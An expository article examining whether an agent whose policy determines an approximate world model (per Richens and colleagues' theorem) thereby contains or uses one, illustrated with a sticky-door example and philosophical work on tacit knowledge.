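# Whether a world model recoverable from a policy means the agent contains or uses one

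## Policies, world models and what is inside an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. A world model describes how the surroundings change in response to actions, and an agent that has one can use it to predict what an action would lead to before taking it. Engineers give some agents an explicit world model but not others, and researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs one to become competent at a wide range of tasks.

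Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough goals, its policy alone determines an approximate model of the environment. An outsider can compute that model by giving the agent goals and noting which actions it picks. They caution that the theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or for any other purpose. The word "contain" makes it easy to confuse what an outsider can compute about an agent with what goes on inside it.

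### States, actions and policies

The state of an environment is a complete description of its condition at one moment. An action is anything the agent can do in a given state. The transition function gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a toy environment with five positions in a row. A step to the right succeeds with probability $p_R$ and a step to the left with probability $p_L$. If a step fails, the agent stays where it is. A successful step off either end puts the agent back in the middle. The layout and these two probabilities determine the whole transition function.

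A policy is a function from the agent's history (what it has observed and done so far) to its next action. A goal-conditioned agent's policy also takes a stated goal as input, so the same history can lead to different actions when the goal changes. The goal might be a single state to reach, a sequence of states to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A policy can be deterministic, with exactly one action for each input, or it can give only a probability for each action. The 2025 theorem covers deterministic agents that see the full state, and Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state.

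Competence needs a number, and the number that Richens and colleagues use is the failure rate, $\delta$. An agent has failure rate at most $\delta$ if, for every goal in some set,

$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\times(\text{best achievable probability}).$$

Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the same row of five positions, and its goal is to reach either end and then be back in the middle on the very next step. If it keeps walking one way, it will eventually reach an end, where it has one try at the jump. Let $p_R = 0.8$ and $p_L = 0.72$. An agent that always goes right succeeds with probability 0.8, which is the best possible. An agent that always goes left succeeds with probability 0.72, which is 10% lower, so its failure rate $\delta$ on this goal is 0.1. The name is slightly unfortunate, since the agent that always goes right fails one time in five but has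 a failure rate of zero, because $\delta$ measures the shortfall relative to the best possible agent.

### One function, many programs

A policy is a function in the mathematical sense, so it specifies which output goes with each input but not how the output is computed. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve times twelve and a child who adds repeatedly compute the same function over that range by different means. Introductory courses such as Drake University's *cs143 lecture3* distinguish the agent function, which maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action, from the agent program, which implements that function inside the agent.

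Many different programs can implement the same function. Two agents with the same policy may therefore differ in what they store, in the computational steps they take, and in which of their parts affect which others. Someone who saw only their inputs and outputs could not tell them apart, except perhaps by how long each takes to respond.

Planning is a property of an agent's program. An agent plans when it predicts the results of candidate actions and chooses by comparing the predictions. In the row of five positions, a planner would use $p_R$ and $p_L$ to calculate success probabilities of 0.8 for going right and 0.72 for going left, and then go right. An agent that goes right only because its designer wired it to would have the same policy on this goal.

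The labels "model-based" and "model-free" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. An early survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a model-free method as one that learns a controller without learning a model, and a model-based method as one that learns a model and uses it to derive a controller. A later survey, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), classifies methods more finely, using two criteria. The first is whether the agent has reversible access to the dynamics. With a model, an agent can try an action, go back, and try a different action from the same state, whereas in the real world it has to carry on from wherever the action left it. The second is whether the agent stores a solution that covers the whole problem, such as a policy. Pure planning has only reversible access, model-free learning has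 only the stored solution, and model-based reinforcement learning has both.

The labels "model-based" and "model-free" describe how people build or train an agent, but neither establishes what the finished agent does when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that a learned world model can support planning at the time of action or supply simulated experience from which a policy improves. An agent that has only practised inside a model could later act without using it, and "model-based" would still correctly describe its training. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) mentions reports of model-free agents that developed what look like internal maps without anyone building them in.

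### What "world model" means

Several research communities use the term "world model" for different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a model of transitions, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose "world model" is its simplified state on a floor plan of the living room. This state represents where the robot is, but doesn't by itself predict where it would be after turning its left wheel. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*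 (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a network learns a world model if it recovers the hidden variables that generated its data.

Some video generators are also called world models. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds software for generating 3D environments, calls the term "overloaded" and sorts current products by their output. Renderers output images for people to look at. They include Google's Genie 3, which generates frames in real time in response to a user. Simulators output the state of the world in a form that other programs can compute on. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions.

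A planner, the last category, takes observations and a goal and outputs an action, so it is a goal-conditioned policy. If planners count as world models, then every goal-conditioned agent has a world model by definition, and there is nothing to prove or dispute. The question is only interesting if "world model" has a stricter meaning.

The stricter meaning, and the one in force from this point on, is that of Richens and colleagues. A world model is an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function whose error has a known limit:

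$$|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon.$$

A representation of the current state alone is not a world model. For example, "the door is closed" only describes a state, while "a push will open the closed door with probability 0.7" is part of a world model.

### The sticky door

Suppose a door sticks, so that a push opens it with probability 0.7. Each push is independent of earlier ones, and the door swings shut after it opens. The relevant part of the transition function is then a single number, $P(\text{open} \mid \text{closed}, \text{push}) = 0.7$.

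A device has to answer questions about this door. For question $(n, r)$, it picks either "at most $r$ openings" or "more than $r$ openings" as its target for $n$ pushes. Someone then makes the pushes, and the device succeeds if its target comes true. (Richens and colleagues base their proof on a choice of this form, with an arbitrary transition in place of the door.) If $n$ runs from 1 to 10 and $r$ from 0 to $n-1$, there are $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ questions, and the device's policy maps each question to one of its two targets.

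The number of openings in $n$ pushes follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of at most $r$ openings is

$$P(X \le r) = \sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k}.$$

If this exceeds one half, "at most $r$" is the better pick. For five pushes and $r = 3$ the sum comes to about 0.472, so "more than 3" is likelier. For five pushes and $r = 4$ it comes to about 0.832, and "at most 4" wins easily. As $r$ rises with $n$ held fixed, the right answer changes once, from "more than" to "at most". Call the smallest $r$ at which "at most" is likelier the switching number for that $n$:

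| Pushes ($n$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

(With one push the only question has $r = 0$, which is below the switching number, so the answer there is always "more than".)

Now take three devices.

The Table stores 55 answers, one for each question. Of these, 39 are "more than" and 16 are "at most". Given a question, it finds the entry and returns it. It does no arithmetic, and no entry depends on any other.

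The List stores the ten switching numbers in the table above. Given $(n, r)$, it looks up the number for $n$ and returns "more than" if $r$ is smaller than that number, and "at most" otherwise. The ten numbers depend on the door, since a much stickier door would require different ones, but none of them is a probability.

The Calculator stores the number 0.7. When given a question, it computes the binomial sum and answers according to whether the result exceeds one half. It predicts how each target would do and picks the better one, so it plans in the sense defined above.

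All three return "more than" for the question $(5, 3)$. The Table looks up the entry, the List compares 3 with 4, and the Calculator computes 0.472. They also agree on the other 54 questions. Each has a failure rate of zero because it always picks the more likely target, even on the question $(2, 1)$, where that target comes true only 51% of the time.

### Four claims, and the word "contains"

Someone who remarks that an agent has a world model might be making any of four claims:

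- The model is *recoverable*: someone can compute it from the agent's input-output behaviour alone.
- The model is *decodable*: a simple function can read it, or the current state of it, from the agent's internal states.
- The model is *represented*: some internal state of the agent stands for how the environment behaves, by a criterion that the person making the claim has to supply.
- The model is *consulted*: some internal component carries information about how the environment behaves, and the computation of the action causally depends on that component in the matching way.

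The claim that a world model can be recovered is about the agent's policy. The Table, the List and the Calculator have the same policy, so anyone who can recover a model from one of them can recover it from all three. The claims that an agent contains or uses a world model are about what is inside it, and the three devices may well differ in that respect.

"Contains" is ambiguous because it fits all four. A shoebox of receipts contains a household's average weekly spending in the sense that someone can calculate it from the receipts, although none of them shows the figure. A bank's annual summary may contain the average in the sense that the figure is printed there. Whether anyone in the household looks at the figure before going shopping is a separate question.

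Researchers use "contain" in the same range of senses. Richens and colleagues write that general agents contain world models, and explain that the policy encodes all the information needed to simulate the environment. This is the receipts sense. Li and colleagues instead say that a network's internal state contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps that state onto the model. They chose this definition to focus on internals rather than behaviour. Their example is a program that perfectly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. They also don't take containing a model, in their sense, to show that the network uses it.

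A paper can move from claiming that a world model is recoverable from an agent to claiming that the agent contains one within a page or two. Cifuentes first makes a claim about recoverability, describing capable agents as containing enough knowledge of their environment for someone to reconstruct it approximately by querying them as black boxes. The introduction then concludes that randomised agents "still have to learn a representation of their environment", which reads like a claim about something inside them. But the querying procedure never examines an internal state. It gets the same 55 answers from the Table and the Calculator, so it produces the same reconstruction for both. Moving from "reconstructible" to "represented" requires a further premise about what the agent is like inside.

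## What can be recovered from an agent's choices

Reconstructing a world model from an agent's choices requires assumptions about the environment and the agent's competence, but not about what is inside the agent. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues take the remaining case and recover the environment from goals and a policy.

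### The theorem

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. It must be stationary, meaning its transition probabilities never change, and communicating, meaning some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A game in which one bad move ends play for good is not communicating. The agent sees the full state and is deterministic.

A goal consists of one sequence of sub-goals or several alternative sequences. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

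Now suppose that the agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $d$, where $d$ is greater than 1. Then its policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with error

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with $P = 0.7$ and an agent that always achieves the best possible success rate, the error bound is 0.145 at depth 21 and about 0.014 at depth 2,001. Greater depth can also compensate for weak performance. If an agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the best achievable success rate on every goal up to depth 2,001, its choices still determine the probability to within 0.046. When $\delta$ is small and $d$ is large, the error shrinks faster than in this formula, on the order of $\delta/\sqrt{d} + 1/d$.

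The bound limits absolute error, so it only weakly constrains estimates of rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.001, but a model with that estimate leaves the transition out. Richens and colleagues accept this, and note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not have learned such rare transitions.

If an agent only has to achieve goals on the very next step, it can act optimally by knowing only which action is best for each goal. Richens and colleagues prove that these choices put no limits on any single transition probability, so the probabilities can't be recovered from them.

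### Working backwards from the sticky door

The proof uses the door questions in reverse, so that an outsider who doesn't know that the door's $p$ is 0.7 can work it out from the answers of the Table, the List or the Calculator.

In the questions about ten pushes, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.350, so a device that always picks the likelier target picks "more than 6" at $r = 6$. The chance of at most 7 is 0.617, so it switches to "at most 7" at $r = 7$. The chance of more than 6 openings rises with $p$ and reaches one half at 0.645, while the chance of at most 7 falls with $p$ and reaches one half at about 0.741. The switch at 7 therefore puts $p$ between those two values.

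Questions about fewer pushes narrow the range for $p$ further. The answer "more than 3" for five pushes requires $p$ to be at least 0.686. The answer "at most 1" for two pushes means that $1 - p^2$ is at least one half, so $p$ is at most 0.707. The full set of 55 answers places $p$ between 0.686 and 0.707, although no device was asked for a probability.

The switching number is the median of the number of openings. Richens and colleagues give $\lfloor p(n+1) \rfloor$ as a closed form for it in their overview of the proof, but that is the formula for the mode, the most likely number of openings. With two pushes, the formula gives 2, but the switching number is 1. This error doesn't affect the full proof, which uses the binomial distribution itself.

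The switch gives a less precise estimate of $p$ when the agent has a nonzero failure rate. If $\delta = 0.1$, picking one target shows only that its chance is at least 90% of the other's. The two answers at ten pushes then put $p$ between 0.635 and 0.750, a slightly wider range than before. Such an agent could also answer the question about two pushes either way, because the targets' chances are 51% and 49%.

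In general, let $r^*$ be the switching number for $n$ tries and $X$ the number of successes. The agent's picks on either side of the switch show that $X \le r^*$ and $X \ge r^*$ each have a chance of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, so $r^*$ cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution. Since $X$ has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$|r^* - np| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{np(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

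Dividing $r^*$ by $n$ gives an estimate of $p$. For the door, the estimate is $7/10$, which happens to be exactly right, but any door with $p$ between 0.645 and 0.741 would give the same estimate.

To extend the door example to any transition, the outsider needs a way to question an agent that can respond only by acting. Richens and colleagues give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways, each with a different first action. It can take action $a$ and then see the transition at most $r$ times in $n$ tries, or take action $b$ and then see it more than $r$ times. The agent's first action shows which option it has picked, so the outsider can ignore everything it does afterwards.

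Because the environment is communicating and "eventually" sets no deadline, a suitable policy can always get back to the starting state for another try. Returning therefore doesn't lower the chance of success, and the best achievable chance is exactly the binomial sum. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for getting back and acting and one for the outcome. With the opening move included, a goal of $n$ tries has depth $2n+1$, which is why $d - 1$ appears in the theorem.

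These goals are clumsy to write out, since "at most 7 openings in ten pushes" allows 968 different orderings of successes and failures. A simpler method compares a run of successes with a run of failures. At $p = 0.7$, three openings in a row (0.343) are more likely than a single failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are not. Those two comparisons place $p$ between 0.682 and 0.724. Cifuentes proved that goals with only two such runs as alternatives are enough in general. For deterministic agents with $\delta$ below one half, the error falls in proportion to $\log n / n$.

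### Extracting models from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tried the run method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They let each agent wander at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps and estimate the transition probabilities from what happened. There were 100 combinations of state and action, so 500 steps allowed about five tries of each and 10,000 steps about a hundred. From then on, each agent pursued goals by planning with its estimates.

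They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices. Its average error across all transitions depended on the agents' experience and on the depth of the goals in the questions:

| Maximum depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

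At every level of experience and every depth, these agents failed completely at some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered good models from the more experienced agents, whose failure rates were low on average. The error in the recovered models fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth that an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04. The theorem gives the same scaling with depth, but for worst cases rather than averages.

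The worst-case condition is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic policy responds only to the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any $\delta$ below 1 it violates the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem can still apply to such an agent up to some depth, but increasing the depth can't make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate.

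The experiment is weaker evidence on the wider question because its agents were model-based by design. It shows that the procedure can recover a model the experimenters built in, but it does not test whether the procedure would recover an equally good one from an agent built without a model.

### The door's number or the device's

For the agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 hardly reduced the error, probably because these agents planned faithfully with poor estimates. Deeper questions recover those estimates more precisely but cannot correct them.

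A faulty Calculator shows the same effect. Suppose it stores 0.5 instead of 0.7. With ten pushes it switches at 5, so the outsider estimates $5/10$, which is the number stored in the device rather than the door's true value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to competent agents. For 100 pushes the faulty device would pick "at most 50", which comes true less than once in 10,000 attempts, so its failure rate is close to 1.

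Richens and colleagues set out to recover the true dynamics, and the assumption of competence is what gets them there, since the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible performance in the real environment. To recover the agent's own beliefs, they change the assumption. The agent must now do nearly as well as possible according to its own model $M$:

$$P_M(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\times(\text{best probability achievable under } M).$$

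The same procedure then returns $M$ with the same error bound. But the new assumption requires the agent to have a model and act consistently with it, so the result can't be used to show that it has one.

An agent's choices alone are not enough to tell which assumption is true of it. Lu and colleagues show how to take a policy that performs badly on some set of goals and construct a different environment in which it performs well on them. An outsider who saw only the policy could mistake the constructed environment for the real one. Lu and colleagues' method checks one transition at a time and certifies those where the agent's choices agree with the transition's true probability. It requires that probability as an input, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or logged data, so it is useful for auditing what an agent gets right but not for learning about an environment that nobody has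 measured.

The procedure can also miss a world model that an agent has. If an agent had accurate beliefs but planned badly with them, its failure rate would be high, and the theorem would not guarantee that the model could be recovered from its choices. Examining the agent's internal states might still reveal the model.

Older theorems also derive beliefs from choices, but they assume that the agent's preferences are coherent rather than, as Richens and colleagues do, that the agent is competent. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility relative to some set of beliefs. Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of the available actions, whereas a policy reveals only the top choice. The beliefs it yields also need not match the environment. Richens and colleagues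 point out that one may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, which requires no learning about the environment. For instance, if the utility function values all outcomes equally, no action is better than any other, whatever the beliefs are.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the conference version of their result as *General agents need world models*, and a poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues shortens this to "Agents = World models". The theorem is narrower than the slogan, since Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with the model or even knows what the model contains.

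### Weaker assumptions and other kinds of competence

Cifuentes's extension to agents that randomise holds only if $\delta$ is below one half. The proof needs this condition because a device that answers the door questions by tossing a fair coin has a failure rate of at most one half, yet its answers carry no information about the door. The device succeeds half the time on every question, which is at least half of the best achievable chance. An agent with a lower failure rate has to favour the more likely target when the gap between the two is large enough, and the outsider looks for the point where this preference reverses. The error still falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but with larger constants and a worse dependence on $\delta$.

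The theorem's extension to agents that see only part of the state holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state, and it can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Its competence lies entirely in its first move, when it has to pick the more likely target. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in this environment could be optimal without its policy depending on the transition probabilities. The extension therefore depends on a broad definition of giving an agent a goal, one that includes goals the agent can't tell it has achieved.

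Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle partial observability differently. They assume that the environment restarts from time to time, so an outsider can recreate the same history and query the agent further. They recover a model of how observations follow one another. If the restarts reproduce the agent's situation only approximately, the extra error is small and bounded, and the outsider needs exponentially fewer samples.

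Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved an earlier theorem about agents that cope with changes to their environment rather than with new goals. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. A causal model specifies what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which events tend to occur together. Suppose a woman checks a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella. To decide well after someone has glued the needle in place, she has to know that the needle doesn't cause the rain, and she couldn't learn that from a record of readings and rainfall alone.

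In the proof, the outsider again looks for the point where the agent's decision switches. The outsider makes one change to the environment with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$, and varies $q$ until the decision switches. Each value of $q$ found this way gives an equation in the unknown probabilities, and enough equations determine all of them. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post that explains the proof, objects that this agent is told directly which change has occurred, whereas a real agent would have to find out through its senses. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without being told is strictly harder, so the theorem would also apply to an agent that managed it.

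Unlike the 2025 theorem, the 2024 theorem requires that the agent's decision not influence the environment, so it covers taking an umbrella but not pushing a door. However, it recovers more about the environment's causal structure. Richens and colleagues compare the two results using an environment in which one variable causes another within a single time step. The transition function is enough to plan for any goal there, but it is almost always compatible with either direction of causation. An agent could therefore be optimal at every goal in a fixed environment even if its policy could not be used to determine which variable was the cause.

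## Whether a policy that determines a model contains it

In their abstract, Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned" a world model. A reader who takes the title of their paper to mean that there is a model somewhere inside the agent is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. A sufficiently competent agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment.
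2. The agent implements that policy.
3. Whatever implements a function contains whatever the function determines.
4. So the agent contains an approximate model of its environment.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it must doubt a premise. The theorem establishes premise 1 for agents that meet its conditions. Premise 2 is close to true by definition. A trained network's weights fix what it would do for every possible input, including goals that nobody will ever give it. A physical machine may overheat or run out of memory, so "implements" involves some idealisation, but people idealise in the same way when they say a pocket calculator multiplies.

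The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the containment premise, whose meaning depends on the word "contains". In a weak sense, a device contains whatever its function determines, as a shoebox of receipts contains a household's average spending. This makes the premise trivially true, and the conclusion just repeats that the model is recoverable. If "contains" instead means that some part of the device stores the model or makes it available, the conclusion is about the agent's insides, but the premise needs its own argument.

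One such argument starts from the fact that a competent agent's choices fit its environment. A different environment would have called for different choices, so something inside the agent must account for the fit. The policy is also a function of the agent's internal activity, as Richens and colleagues note when they compare their method with probes. A complete description of the agent's insides therefore determines the policy, and through it the model. This is all true, but only of the agent as a whole. A complete description of the Table's insides is a list of 55 answers, and the outsider still has to derive 0.7 from them.

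The argument doesn't establish that the agent learned anything, either. Someone could fill in a blank table by tossing a coin for each entry. The chance of producing the Table this way is one in $2^{55}$, or about 36 quadrillion, but the result would have a failure rate of zero. The outsider would then recover the door's opening probability from it, even though its maker had never seen the door.

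### Determined but not available

The number 3233 determines its prime factors, 53 and 61, since no other primes have that product. But a device that stores 3233 may not be able to use the factors. If a lock opens with the code 53, the device can't open it until something finds the code by dividing 3233 by each prime in turn, up to the sixteenth. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, no publicly known method could find the factors in a practical time on an ordinary computer, although the product determines them just as fully.

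Functions can determine things in the same unhelpful way. Multiplication determines the factors of every composite number, because the factors are the inputs that produce that number. By the containment premise, a calculator that can only multiply contains the factors of every composite number that fits on its display. This is an odd conclusion, because the calculator would be no help to anyone who wanted to know those factors.

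Claude Shannon's theory of information treats 3233 and its pair of factors as equally informative, because each determines the other. It ignores the work of getting from one to the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes this work into account. They define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, which are the functions that a particular user is able to compute. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average error (measured by log loss) that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves on $Y$ when it can see $X$, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ be the lowest when it can't. The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is the difference:

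$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every function, this reduces to Shannon's measure. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, computation can create usable information. A program that factors 3233 and writes down 53 adds no information by Shannon's measure, but the device at the lock can now use the result.

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, had earlier applied a similar idea to minds. On his account, the less computation a user needs to extract information from a representation, the more explicit that information is. For most people, "the fifth root of 3125" represents 5 less explicitly than the numeral does. The expression would be more explicit for a creature that had memorised the powers of five, because it could retrieve the answer from memory.

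Suppose a robot contains one of the door devices, and another part of the robot needs the average number of pushes it takes to open the door, which is $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. If the device is the Calculator, that part can divide 1 by the stored number. The Table stores no such number, so the robot would have to work backwards from the 55 answers, which only narrow the average to between about 1.41 and 1.46.

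The factoring example exaggerates the difficulty, though, because recovering a model from a policy is not computationally hard in the way factoring large numbers is. In the procedure of Richens and colleagues, the number of questions per transition grows only in proportion to the depth of the goals, and the same procedure works on every agent the theorem covers. A robot could even run it on itself, by putting the 55 questions to its own Table and using the answers to narrow down the probability. It could then use its estimate of 0.7 for other purposes. But that robot would also have a part that does the extracting, which the Table lacks, and the theorem doesn't imply that a competent agent has one.

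The same problem arises for researchers who look inside a network. Li and colleagues allow only simple functions as decoders because their definition of containing a world model would be trivial if it allowed any function. If a decoder has to be extremely complex, its success may show little more than that the input carried the information and the network preserved it.

### What the outsider supplies

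Premise 1 leaves out that the outsider has to know the agent is competent. For each door question, the right answer changes at a single value of the opening probability. The 55 questions therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 56 intervals, and, ignoring exact ties, every door in the same interval has the same set of right answers. So at most 56 of the $2^{55}$ possible sets of answers are fully competent for some door. An outsider who knows that a device is fully competent can rule out all the rest in advance, and six well-chosen questions are then enough to identify the device's set. Without that knowledge, even all 55 answers are compatible with any door.

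The opening probability can also be recovered under a different assumption. A device that always picks the less likely target would give the opposite answer to the Table's on every question. The theorem doesn't apply to this device, because its failure rate on some questions is nearly 1. But an outsider who knows how it picks can reverse its answers and recover the probability just as accurately.

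In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) gives an example in which the interpreter has to supply much more. He imagines writing directions from a reader's house to his own that mention only left and right turns and how many intersections and houses to count. In one sense the directions carry the information that he lives in a certain place, and the reader can fairly complain if they lead to the bus depot. But no one could work out where he lives from the directions and the starting address without following the route through the streets or on a detailed map. Cummins concludes that the information is as much in the geography as in the directions.

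The outsider who questions the Table doesn't need a map. They use the assumption of competence to interpret the answers, but that assumption includes no figure for the door. They get 0.7 rather than 0.4 from the answers themselves, so they haven't read the recovered model into the device. Richens and colleagues make a related point in favour of their method, which takes only the policy as input. When researchers instead train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both.

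### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Even if extraction took no effort and required no assumptions, the containment premise would still have a problem, because many different programs can have the same policy. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine discusses a similar problem for grammar. He imagines two systems of English grammar that generate exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned system that draws on Latin, boys at another learn it from a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each system *guides* only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the behaviour of native speakers, though neither guides them.

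Quine describes fitting as a matter of true description and guiding as a matter of cause and effect. He also holds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, no rule guides any of the door devices, but the causal part of his distinction still applies to them. The rule "compute the binomial sum with 0.7 and compare it with one half" fits all three devices, but it describes the causes of the answers only in the Calculator.

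Quine was criticizing Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar and not another that generates the same sentences. Quine allowed that this might be true, but asked what evidence could show it. Since both grammars generate the same well-formed sentences, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the transformations or inferences that speakers are disposed to accept. Asking speakers whether the real parts of a sentence ABC are AB and C or A and BC can't settle the matter, because the linguist doesn't yet know what "real parts" means. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky met Quine's criticisms, but argues that he did not.

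The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, and Martin Davies refined it in 1987. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter about how people understand pictures, explains both versions. Evans considers a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is happy" and "Harry is sad". One theory of the language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence, while another has 20, one for each name and one for each predicate. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so both fit a speaker who understands all 100.

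Evans proposes that a speaker tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory only if a separate disposition corresponds to each axiom. For the "John" axiom, he requires a single state that helps to cause all ten of the speaker's judgements about sentences containing "John". In a looser sense of "disposition", a speaker who had memorised 100 separate meanings would also count as having the disposition for "John", because they too would be disposed to understand every sentence about John. Wright (1986) says in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on Evans's view, a satisfactory theory of meaning has to respect the causal structure of the physical states behind a speaker's dispositions.

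Davies's version refers only to whole sentences. The axioms that give the meanings of "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" settle the meaning of "Harry is happy". If a speaker tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory, the internal states that explain her understanding of the first two sentences must also be enough to explain her understanding of the third, even if she has never heard it. In a speaker with 100 separate states, the states that explain her understanding of the first two would not be enough to explain her understanding of the third.

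This partly meets Quine's demand for evidence, since the way a speaker gains or loses abilities can reveal the structure. If an injury destroys the state for "John", a speaker of the first kind loses ten sentences at once. A speaker of the second kind could lose "John is happy" and keep the other nine.

Davies described a brain in which the effects of damage would be misleading. It has 100 compartments, each storing the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, they form a grid with one row for each name and one column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. Blocking a row disables all ten sentences containing one name, as losing one axiom would in someone who knew the 20 axioms. But this person has only memorised 100 separate meanings. Davies therefore also required that if a speaker changes her mind about what one sentence means, her understanding of related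 sentences changes to match. The grid fails this condition because each compartment holds a separate entry.

### Repairing the door devices

The same test separates the Table, the List and the Calculator. Suppose someone oils the door, so that a push now opens it with probability 0.9. The ten switching numbers, which were 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, should now be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Twelve of the 55 right answers change from "at most" to "more than". None of the devices can learn, so someone has to correct what they store.

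| Device | Stored items | Items to change | Answers that depend on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| List | 10 | 9 | 1 to 10 |
| Table | 55 | 12 | 1 |

In the Calculator, replacing 0.7 with 0.9 corrects all twelve wrong answers and leaves the other 43 unchanged. The stored number helps cause every answer, so it is the kind of common cause that Evans's test requires. The List has ten common causes, each more limited in scope. Its number for ten pushes affects the answers to all ten questions about ten pushes, and changing it from 7 to 9 corrects two of them but doesn't change any answers about nine pushes. In the Table, each entry affects only its own answer.

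A partial repair makes the difference visible in behavior. If the engineer corrects only the Table's answers about ten pushes, its answer there will be "more than 8", which is the better choice only if the door opens with probability of at least about 0.838. Its answer for two pushes will still be "at most 1", which is right only if the probability is no more than 0.707, so no single door fits both answers. The List can become inconsistent in the same way, but the Calculator can't, because its answers are always right for a door whose opening probability is the number it stores.

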